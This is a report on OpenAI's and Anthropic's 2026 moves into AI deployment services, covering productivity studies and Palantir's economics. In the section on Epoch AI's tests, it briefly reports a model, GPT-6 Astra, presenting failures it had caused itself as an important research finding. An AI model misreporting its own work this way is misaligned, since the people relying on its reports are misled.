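# Why OpenAI and Anthropic moved into AI deployment services in 2026

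## What the two companies did in May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop the large AI models behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. In May 2026, a week apart, each announced a new company to install its models in other businesses. Anthropic founded its company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. It had no name at first and became Ode with Anthropic in July. OpenAI named its company the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. Both new companies sell AI deployment services, in which their engineers and consultants connect a model to a customer's data, software and procedures, and keep the resulting system running.

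This was not an obvious business for either company. A developer can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers, paying mainly for more computing as use grows, while a services company needs more engineers whenever it takes on more work. Engineers who could do this work were scarce in 2026.

### How they had sold to businesses before

The simplest option for a business was a subscription, which let its staff use ChatGPT or Claude much as a private person would, with some added security and controls. A business could also pay by usage for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI reported in *1 million business customers* (2025) that more than 1 million organisations paid it in one of these two ways. Anthropic's range was similar. INDmoney, an Indian investment platform,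 lists business subscriptions, API use and the coding assistant Claude Code as Anthropic's main sources of revenue, and Sacra, a research firm, notes that developers can also reach Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock.

Customers who wanted help with installation mostly got it from other firms, often systems integrators such as Accenture or Capgemini, which install and connect other companies' technology for large customers. Anthropic had already been signing up such partners. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude, and Infosys built Claude into its own platform in February 2026, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. On 12 March 2026 Anthropic turned these arrangements into a formal programme, the Claude Partner Network, and committed $100 million to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network*.

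OpenAI had taken a similar step on 23 February, when it announced multi-year partnerships with Accenture, Capgemini, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*, 2026). BCG and McKinsey would mainly help executives decide where to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and how to reorganise around them. Accenture and Capgemini would also do the technical work of connecting systems, including data architecture and cloud infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

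Both developers also had some of their own engineers working with customers. OpenAI promised that its team would work alongside the consultants. Anthropic had an applied AI team, though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* pointed out that such a team could grow only so far. Both were therefore already doing this work before May 2026, when each set up a separate company for it, with outside investors' money to hire people or buy the firms that already employed them.

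The software industry had a rough precedent in Avanade, a joint venture that Microsoft and Accenture formed in 2000 to install Windows and other Microsoft products in large organisations. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* made the comparison in March but called it inexact. Accenture eventually took control of Avanade and Microsoft kept a minority stake, whereas OpenAI has kept majority ownership of DeployCo.

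### What a deployment company adds

In *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026), Anthropic announced its venture and gave the example of a network of physician practices with several sites. The network's clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding (turning a visit into the codes used for billing), prior authorisations (getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance) and compliance reviews.

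If the network buys subscriptions, a doctor can paste notes into Claude and ask for a summary. But Claude has no connection to the patient's record or the insurer's forms, so somebody still has to copy everything across. With API access, the network could build those connections itself if it employed people who knew how. Anthropic argued that most companies of this size, from community banks to regional health systems, do not employ such people.

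A deployment company supplies those people. A forward-deployed engineer is employed by the deployment company but works inside the customer's organisation and builds the system there. In the medical example, the engineers would start by talking to clinicians and IT staff, then build tools that fit the way the staff already work. OpenAI (2026) described a similar process for DeployCo. Its engineers first diagnose where AI could create the most value, then choose a few priority workflows with the customer's managers. For each workflow, they design, build, test and install a system that connects to the customer's data, tools and controls.

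If the first tool drafted authorisation requests and one clinic tried it for six weeks, that would be a pilot, or limited trial. The tool is in production once staff at all the sites rely on it in their daily work. By then it must handle every insurer's rules, someone has to catch incorrect drafts, and someone has to fix the tool when it stops working. A pilot can go well without any of this in place. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) identifies integration, evaluation and changes to people's jobs as the difficult parts.

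The work continues after installation. In a joint press release published by Blackstone (2026), the founders of Anthropic's venture argued that Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly, so a system built on it has to change too. They presented close contact with Anthropic's researchers as an advantage of the new company. OpenAI made the same case for DeployCo, whose engineers could build with the next models in mind. Outside consultants probably share this advantage to a lesser degree, since OpenAI had already promised its consulting partners access to its research teams and some insight into its plans.

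A private equity firm such as Blackstone buys companies with its clients' money, tries to raise their value and sells them, usually within several years. A company that it owns or controls is called a portfolio company. The network of physician practices could easily be one. Blackstone and its partners named both their own portfolio companies and independent businesses among the venture's first customers.

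### From the first reports to the launches

The plans became public in pieces over two months, at first almost entirely through people who would not give their names.

- 11 March: The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was discussing a joint venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and other private equity firms to sell its technology to companies they backed. The venture would offer consulting in the style of Palantir, a software company known for placing engineers with customers. The news agency behind Reuters' *Anthropic in talks with private equity firms on AI joint venture* could not immediately verify the story.
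- 16 March: OpenAI was in advanced talks about a venture of its own with the private equity firms TPG, Advent International and Bain Capital and the asset manager Brookfield, according to four people quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment on the joint venture. Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, did confirm by email that the company was "building a deployment arm".
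- 23 March: The two developers were by now competing for the same kind of investor. People familiar with the talks said in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) that OpenAI was offering a guaranteed minimum return and Anthropic was not.
- 22 April: Quartz (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's venture would complete its fundraising in early May.
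- 4 May: Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced their company. On the same day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors, a story retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*.
- 5 May: Reuters reported that both ventures were in talks to buy services firms.
- 11 May: OpenAI launched DeployCo and said that it had agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

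On 5 May, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic ventures in talks to buy AI services firms, sources say* reported how the two companies planned to find staff. OpenAI's venture was in the advanced stages of three deals. Five people said that the AI companies wanted to bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants, and that the ventures would probably spend most of the capital they had raised on buying engineering services and consulting firms. Both companies declined to comment.

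Reuters also pointed out that the two best-known developers of business AI were looking to bring in consultants, even though people often describe the industry as a high-margin software business that might make consultants unnecessary.

Six days later OpenAI confirmed some of this. It named one purchase, Tomoro, which still needed regulatory approval, and said it would use the initial investment of more than $4 billion to expand operations and acquire firms. It did not say how much would go to each, so the claim that most of the money was meant for acquisitions rests on the unnamed sources, as does the figure of three advanced deals. Tomoro's staff would account for only part of the hundreds of people those sources had mentioned. Tomoro had been formed in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI (Kachwala and Vinn, 2026, *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment*).

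### Three reasons, and who gave them

Most of the explanations on offer in the spring of 2026 come down to three:

1. Companies were getting less out of AI than the models could already do, because too few people knew how to fit the models into a working business.
2. Private equity firms own or influence many companies, so an agreement with a few investors could open the way to hundreds of customers.
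3. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for business buyers ahead of planned stock market listings, and a customer with a system built around one company's model would find it hard to switch.

The companies and their partners publicly cited mainly a shortage of skills. Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's products for financial services, told Axios that there was "a big gap between what AI can do today" and the value customers were getting. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, called the supply of skilled people one of the most significant bottlenecks to business adoption. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs spoke of a "big shortage" in a television interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026). Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, put the emphasis slightly differently, saying that demand for Claude was growing faster than any single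 way of delivering it could handle. Rao's remark is compatible with Lin's, since a company can want Claude and still be unable to install it. But all four had a stake in a business that sells the missing skills, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the shortage was as bad as they said.

Both companies were also fairly open about where customers would come from. OpenAI said that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsored more than 2,000 businesses. Blackstone and the other founders of Anthropic's venture expected to benefit from a network of hundreds of companies. Neither developer cited rivalry with the other as a reason for the move in its launch statement.

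The evidence for that motive came from unnamed sources. Three of them told Reuters that the developers were courting private equity firms because those firms control businesses and influence what they spend on software and AI. A week later, two people familiar with the talks added a financial motive. They told Reuters that a joint venture could absorb the high upfront cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease the pressure on the developers' accounts before they went public.

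Such sources may well have known more than the press releases revealed, but the talks were still going on and some sources may have wanted to influence the terms. Their record was good on the outline of the deals but less reliable on the details. In March, a source correctly told Axios that OpenAI would probably own a majority of its venture and staff it with forward-deployed engineers. According to other reports that month, the private equity firm Permira was in talks with Anthropic, but Anthropic did not name it among its backers in May. On Tuesday 5 May, one person told Reuters to expect OpenAI's announcement that week, but it came the following Monday. The guaranteed return is harder to judge, because OpenAI left it out of the launch announcement, while Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported it as part of the deal.

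Matt Kropp, of BCG's AI unit, described "a big race to lock in" business customers. He told Reuters that a company with a customised model in its systems would find it much harder to switch to a competing provider. His job gave him a good view of this, but BCG was also one of OpenAI's consulting partners. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the two developers kept copying each other's moves. Although Nachmann had just said that Anthropic's venture would not act like a traditional consultancy, Mueller said both ventures looked very much like consultancies, whatever the companies called them.

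The sharpest disagreement was over whom the new companies would compete with. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street*, saw a direct challenge to the world's largest consulting firms, in a market where companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. Winning some of that business would be a motive in itself, but the challenge was the journalist's inference. Anthropic said its venture would add capacity for mid-sized companies while systems integrators continued to lead the work for the largest ones, and it enrolled the new company in the same partner network as Accenture and Deloitte. OpenAI also promised to work alongside its consulting partners, but it set no limit on the size of DeployCo's customers.

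## What studies found about AI and company productivity

Nicholas Lin of Anthropic said a reason for the new ventures was the "big gap" between what AI can do and what customers get from it. That gap justifies a services company only if the models can do valuable work and companies are getting much less than that value. Poor installation must also cause much of the gap, because the engineers' job is to improve installation.

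Studies of AI and productivity measure different things, and people often quote one kind as if it were another. Some researchers time a task, such as writing an authorisation request, with and without AI. Others look at a firm's sales, costs, employment or output per hour. For a country, the usual measure is labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked. A large gain in task speed can have little visible effect on a firm's results, and even less on a country's.

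### From time saved on a task to hours saved in a firm

Suppose AI cuts the time needed for certain tasks by 30%, those tasks make up 20% of the work, and half the staff use the tool. The firm then saves 30% × 20% × 50%, or 3% of its hours. In a company of 200 people, that equals the working time of six, but it is spread across 100 users, who each save about two and a half hours a week. Managers can't cut costs or take on new clients with time saved in such small amounts.

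If the company redesigns the work so that AI speeds up 60% of it and 90% of the staff take part, the saving rises to about 16%, with the same model and the same gain on each task.

| What the company changes | Share of work covered | Share of staff using AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Gets more staff to use the tool | 20% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Redesigns the work, same users | 60% | 50% | 9% |
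| Does both | 60% | 90% | 16.2% |

Training might be enough for the second row, but the third usually requires AI deployment services. So the example fairly states Lin's case in numbers.

The estimate is also generous, because a company will probably start with the tasks that suit AI best, so the saving on the added tasks may be well below 30%. If staff have to check and correct so much AI output that the average saving drops to 10%, the full redesign saves 5.4% of hours. That is no better than getting more people to use the original tool, and the company still has to pay the engineers.

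### How capable the models are

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results had shown the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

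Those gains came mainly on tasks, such as coding, whose answers a computer can check. A 50% success rate is tolerable there because failed attempts are easy to spot and discard, but it would be too low for running an insurance desk. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America reported that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

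In a test closer to ordinary office work, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. It graded the output with the rubric it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average.

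They counted this as a failure because a person would have to check and repair each piece of work. A hurried reader would also miss some of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graphic where the human designer had made a simple one.

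A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, so a top ranking there did not mean a model could do the work unaided. Epoch is a single, rather unusual employer, and its research tasks are probably harder than much of the paperwork that Anthropic and OpenAI propose to automate. But the models on sale when the two ventures launched in May were older than those tested in November, so the gap at that time should not be attributed entirely to the customers.

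### What executives reported before the launches

The best evidence on what companies were gaining from AI shortly before the launches is a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Research teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that 69% of the firms were using AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

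In its summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, reports that 89% of executives saw no change in labour productivity. The other answers leaned slightly towards gains, and the researchers estimated an average increase of 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the following three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.3%. The researchers also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who expected only 0.9%.

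These answers are opinions, and executives cannot observe what their firms would have produced without AI. But the answers on usage help explain the answers on productivity. The American employees averaged about 1.8 hours of AI use a week. If AI cut the time their tasks took by 30%, those 1.8 hours replaced about 2.6 hours of unaided work, saving roughly 2% of a 40-hour week. A chief executive could easily fail to notice a gain of that size over three years. On these figures, many companies had AI but hardly used it, which supports the first half of Lin's argument.

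Other surveys seem to have found otherwise. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025) was the third yearly survey of business leaders on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective. Its best-known result was that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on their investment. *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasted this with a far more negative result from two months earlier.

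That is compatible with the 89% who saw no change in productivity. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves an office worker about an hour a month. The return is then positive, even excellent, though the firm's output per hour has barely changed. For companies planning to charge for teams of engineers, output per hour matters more, because a customer cannot recover the cost of such a team from savings of an hour a month.

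### MIT NANDA on outside partners and in-house projects

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) made the gloomier claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The report came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops technical standards for AI agents. Its research dates from the first half of 2025 and concerns models that are now long out of date, but it directly compares companies that worked with outside partners and companies that built AI systems themselves. Anyone making the case for a services business in early 2026 would have wanted to quote it.

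Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated a custom or task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. About 67% of partnerships with outside suppliers reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools that companies built internally.

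Critics first challenged the 95% figure. In August 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who had read the document several times without finding where the number came from. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that if 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, then a quarter of those that tried succeeded, and the 95% includes the 80% that never tried. The bar for success was also high, since a tool counted only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The 5% amounts to two or three of the 52 organisations.

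Wiblin also raised a possible conflict of interest, since the people behind the report were all working on AI agents in some form and concluded that businesses needed AI agents, preferably from an outside supplier. Raynovich pointed out that NANDA's technology builds on standards from Anthropic and Google.

Both critics gave less attention to the comparison between partners and in-house teams, but it also has problems. The report's text gives 67% and 33% as success rates, while a table on the same page lists nearly the same figures under "% of Deployments", where they add up to almost 100, as shares of a single total would. If two-thirds of all successful deployments came from partnerships, a reader could not tell which approach succeeded more often without knowing how many projects of each kind companies had started. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked precise data on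 this.

If the success rate was 67% for partnerships and 33% for internal projects, the overall rate must fall between the two, but it is 25% in the pilot figures. The definitions of success may have differed, which the report notes can happen, but then the two results can't be combined.

Even a sound comparison would not establish cause because, as Challapally and colleagues warned, companies that chose partners might already have differed in their skill at buying technology, willingness to take risks or technical staff. They also listed a third arrangement, in which an internal team and an outside supplier develop the system together, but had too little data to quantify it. Forward-deployed engineers who work alongside a customer's own staff arguably fit this arrangement.

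Some of the report's other findings have mixed implications for a services company. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to get from pilot to full implementation, while large enterprises took nine months or more. That speed makes mid-sized firms attractive customers, but it gives little reason to think they needed the most help. Successful buyers demanded deep customisation, yet tools that required extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage.

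The most important confusion is over the phrase "learning gap". Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) took it to mean that people and organisations did not know how to use the tools or design work around them. Lin said something very similar the following spring. Challapally and colleagues mostly meant that the tools did not learn. They wrote that the core barrier was systems that forget feedback and fail to adapt, rather than infrastructure, regulation or talent. Engineers could help with either problem, because they can build a store of past corrections around a model. But if the fault lay in the product, a better product could also fix it, and the buyer might never need a consultant.

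Fortune also cited a lower failure rate from S&P Global, which had found that companies abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. That rate is still high and suggests that companies had trouble moving from pilot to production, but it fits the other evidence better than the MIT figure does.

### Newer evidence from company records

Several studies from the second half of 2026 did not rely on asking executives for their impressions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms, collected by a company that tracks software teams. Because the firms adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet done so.

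Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the reason was code review, in which another engineer reads a change before the team accepts it. Engineers produced code faster, but changes then queued for review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A services team could help by redesigning the review process or automating part of the testing, but it could do less about delays caused by weaker code.

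The largest effect was among small merchants on a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, which in 2024 added generative AI to the software merchants already used to run their shops. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) matched merchants that adopted it with similar ones that did not, all with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through a 47% rise in the number of orders. Adopters changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order, and the smallest firms had the largest proportional gains.

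An effect that large could reflect which merchants adopted the tools, since ambitious merchants may adopt first and would have grown anyway. Barwick and colleagues checked for this with a second statistical method and got consistent results. They also found that product categories grew as a whole, so adopters were not merely taking sales from competitors. Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher productivity, but staff time per order also fell, which suggests that productivity rose.

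The result both supports and complicates Lin's argument. The merchants gained a lot from AI that was connected to their data and daily routines, but the platform made that connection once for all of them, without sending an engineer to each shop. It could do so because they all used the same software. A network of physician practices and a regional bank have much less in common, and their records are spread across many different systems. Where businesses do share a system, its supplier may be able to connect AI to their data and routines more cheaply than a deployment company can.

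*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, used monthly Danish payroll data to track firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its previous trend than employment at non-adopters. The entire difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but showed no sign of extra layoffs. In occupations exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

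Those firms became more productive if they kept up their output, but Bonin and colleagues measured jobs, and a firm can also hire less because business is bad. The finding seems to conflict with what the executives reported, which was no effect on employment. However, the two studies cover different countries and firms of different sizes, and a manager who never advertises a vacancy may not think of that as an effect of AI. These small companies changed how they hired well before OpenAI or Anthropic had a deployment company that could sell to them.

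Smaller firms are generally slower to take up AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for the business association Eurochambres, found this in every European country studied between 2021 and 2025. Greater adoption was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Colajanni's method removes lasting differences between the groups compared, but it cannot rule out that firms doing well had more money to spend on AI. The findings on adoption fit Anthropic's account of a mid-sized customer without its own specialists.

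### Whole economies

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth had been small so far. The paper mostly uses evidence up to June 2026. American productivity growth had picked up, but probably for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

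By November the findings had changed only a little. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building and equipping data centres had raised American gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure spending on AI and spending by people whose shares have gone up. Furman left out the benefits to companies that use AI, and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

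In July, Furman estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026). Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that there had been no AI miracle. He calculated that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from firms getting more out of the same labour and equipment, and that in 2026 firms were getting less out of them.

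We can learn little from this about whether a well-installed system works. If one firm in ten raised its productivity by 5% and the rest stayed the same, the average for firms of equal size would rise by only 0.5%. National figures are therefore equally consistent with Lin's gap and with AI being less useful than its makers believe.

### Why the gap exists, and what engineers could do about it

Some of the gap may be measurement error. A vice-president of procurement at a large drug company told Challapally and colleagues that faster work by the purchasing team helped scientists get their tools sooner, but that this was several steps removed from anything in the company's accounts. Employees also use AI without telling anyone. Workers at more than 90% of the companies in the same survey regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription.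 Surveys of finance directors miss the time employees save with AI when they use it to write a better report or go home earlier.

Deployment services could help with measurement by recording how long a process takes before the engineers arrive and after they leave. That would show existing value but not create any. Measurement problems also cannot explain all of the findings. Chen and Stratton counted the software itself, and much of the gain in coding was still lost before the end of the process.

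Unreliable performance is a harder problem for the services argument, because the models fell short on Epoch's tasks even with access to tools and context. Engineers can choose tasks where errors do little harm, supply the missing documents, test the system on old cases and send doubtful cases to a person. These measures will not improve the model's judgement, but they can turn an unreliable model into a usable system. Every human check reduces the time saved, however, as in the example where the average saving falls to 10%.

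Much of this improvement will come from new models, whether or not engineers are on site. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Better models help a developer with its own services company, as both ventures argued at their launch, but they may also reduce the customer's need for engineers.

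A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. At first, a firm spends time and money on training, new procedures and working out what the technology is good for. The accounts include those hours immediately, but any extra output comes later.

In his July remarks to Feng, Furman described firms at different points on this curve. Some had hired many people to explore AI without yet knowing how to use it, so their hours rose, their output did not, and their productivity fell. Most had not started in earnest. Perhaps 10% had learned how to use AI and were seeing substantial gains. Furman was optimistic about the others. He thought companies were using only a small part of what existing models could do, so productivity would rise even if the models never improved again. Lin made the same claim, but Furman was an economist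 who was not launching a services company. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) had similarly argued that steam engines and semiconductors created much of their value only after firms put them to widespread practical use.

Disappointing results today fit the J-curve theory as well as good ones do, which makes it convenient for anyone selling AI. The theory can be tested by checking whether firms that started using AI early pull ahead of similar firms that started later. Early adopters among the Chinese merchants pulled ahead within about two years, but they needed little reorganisation. Mihov's figures show no such upturn for the economy as a whole.

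Deployment engineers could shorten the low part of the curve by applying what they had learned from other customers. According to Axios, Anthropic's venture planned to develop "templates" that would make successful approaches easier to copy between firms. At first, however, the engineers add to a customer's costs without a matching increase in output, which lowers productivity further before it starts to rise. They also cannot decide which manager loses staff or who is responsible for an automated decision. Respondents to MIT NANDA's survey rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the highest barrier.

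The remaining explanation, poor implementation, is the one that OpenAI and Anthropic's services most directly address. The low hours of use in the executive survey, the backlog at code review and the success of AI inside the Chinese merchants' existing software suggest that it accounts for part of the gap. The same model can do much more when it is connected to the right systems and the process around it is redesigned. There is much less evidence that an outside team is the best way to make these changes. That evidence comes largely from the MIT comparison, whose numbers might not be success rates. The Chinese platform's experience also suggests that in some industries the existing software supplier could make the changes for all its customers at once.

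## Palantir and the practice of placing engineers with customers

Palantir's accounts provide the closest thing to long-term evidence on outside engineering teams. The company started in 2003 with software for American counterterrorism work and later added business customers such as Airbus. In May 2026, Reuters described the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures as a large-scale version of Palantir's method of placing engineers with customers.

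### What the engineers do

Suppose the network of physician practices wants Claude to draft its prior authorisation requests. Claude can write one in seconds, and nearly all of the labour goes into the work surrounding the drafting.

The engineers first have to find the right task. Managers may ask for help with clinical notes because doctors complain about them most, even though the network loses more money on refused authorisations. The staff who send the authorisation requests know where the process goes wrong, and they know things that no manual contains, such as which insurer expects a phone call before the form.

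Next, the engineers need access to data. Patient records are confidential, so the network's lawyers and security staff must decide what the model may read, where the data may go and who may see the output. A receptionist who can't open a psychiatric file must not be able to learn its contents by asking the tool. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, the prospectus for its 2020 stock market listing, states that when an organisation's data sits in separate systems, people pull it out by hand and email it around, which leads to mistakes and makes oversight harder.

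Then the engineers connect the existing software. One practice may keep its records in a product from 2009, another may use something newer, and billing may run on a third product, with a different number for the same patient in each. They write code that fetches and matches the records, so that the model receives a single record with the patient's diagnosis, history and insurer. Palantir bases the case for its own software on this step. Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* quotes the company's argument that a language model's text is worth little until software ties it to "objects in the real world".

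The tool now works, but nobody knows how often its drafts are right. To test it, the engineers could take 500 old requests with known outcomes, have the tool draft them again and ask experienced staff to grade the results. If 95% are acceptable and the network sends 400 requests a day, staff can expect about 20 bad drafts daily.

The engineers' next job is handling exceptions, so that staff can catch those 20 bad drafts. They might have the tool pass a quarter of the requests, such as those with missing notes or unusual drugs, to a person. If that quarter contains 16 of the bad drafts, staff handle 100 cases a day and the other 300 still include four errors. Finding a rule that picks out risky cases this well can take many attempts, and a rule that works for one insurer may fail for another.

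Staff also need training in when to trust a draft. Some will approve every draft unread and others will retype them all, and either habit removes much of the benefit. Palantir warned investors that introducing this kind of software could be difficult for political as well as technical reasons, since new technology often comes with a new organisational structure.

After that the system needs maintenance, because insurers change their forms and the developer replaces the model. A new model may be better on average but worse at one insurer's forms, so the engineers should run the 500 test cases again before switching. Maintenance was a large job at Palantir even without language models. By the second quarter of 2020, its engineers could manage more than 41,000 upgrades a week across its installations.

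### How early losses can turn into profit

All this work comes before the customer has seen much benefit, and in 2019 Palantir generally paid for it. Palantir sorted its customers into three phases at the end of each year:

- Acquire: customers who had brought in less than $100,000 that year, typically during a short pilot that cost them little or nothing.
- Expand: customers who had brought in more than $100,000 but cost Palantir more than they paid.
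- Scale: customers who had brought in more than $100,000 and paid more than they cost.

Palantir's contribution margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of delivering the software and of sales and marketing. Those costs exclude staff pay in shares. The prospectus gives this margin for each group in 2019 and for the same customers in the first half of 2020.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Revenue in 2019 | Contribution in 2019 | Revenue, first half of 2020 | Contribution, first half of 2020 |
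|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | $0.6 million | Loss of $65.4 million | $18.8 million | Loss of $13.9 million |
| Expand | $176.3 million | Margin of −43% | $160.5 million | Margin of 35% |
| Scale | $565.7 million | Margin of 55% | $296.3 million | Margin of 68% |

Reading across a row is more informative than reading down the 2019 column because a row follows the same customers over time. The column doesn't show that customers become profitable as they mature, since Scale customers are profitable by definition.

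The Expand group cost Palantir about $252 million in 2019, an average of $126 million per half-year, against average half-year revenue of $88 million. In the first half of 2020, it cost about $104 million and brought in $160 million. Costs had fallen by roughly a sixth and revenue had risen by about four-fifths, so most of the turnaround came from customers paying more. In the Scale group, most of the improvement came from costs, which fell by a quarter while revenue rose by only about 5% on the same basis. Such a fall in costs would be expected if established customers needed fewer engineers.

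Some of the improvement in the Expand group may be chance, since accounts that lose money one year tend to look better the next. But chance should have lowered the Scale group's margin, because Palantir had picked those accounts for having a good year, and that margin rose too. I would not read much more into the figures, because they cover one half-year at the start of a pandemic. Returns on pilots were also uneven, with the top quarter of Acquire customers bringing in 65% of that group's revenue in 2020.

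Contribution margin also makes Palantir's finances look better than they were, because it leaves out other running costs. Euromoney's *Corporate finance* mocked the prospectus for using the "infamous contribution margin". In 2019 the omitted costs included $306 million for research and development and $321 million for administration. Palantir's net loss that year was $580 million, and it had lost money every year since its founding.

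The later results are much better. Stock Analysis on Net's *Reportable Segments*, which also uses contribution, puts the margin of Palantir's government business at 65.6% in 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the whole company had adjusted operating income of $1.43 billion on revenue of $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That margin is about 62%, even after deducting research and administration. The method can evidently become very profitable, though Palantir took more than 17 years to show it.

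Customers now pay for at least some of the pilots. Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, gave two examples on the November earnings call, in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An industrial materials company went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year. A home appliance company started with a $1 million pilot in the second quarter and had committed to $15 million a year by the end of the third. Palantir chose which customers to mention, and its total contract value grew by only 6% over the year, far more slowly than revenue. Fortune (2026) earlier described the short, intensive "boot camps" through which Palantir sells its AI software.

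OpenAI and Anthropic may find these economics hard to copy with smaller customers. Palantir's average customer paid it $5.6 million in 2019, and it estimated that its commercial market included only about 6,000 companies, each with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A community bank can't sign contracts large enough to make up for a large upfront loss. Palantir also kept the later profits. If a customer pays one company for engineers and another for the model, the early losses and later profits may go to different owners.

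### Turning one customer's system into the next customer's starting point

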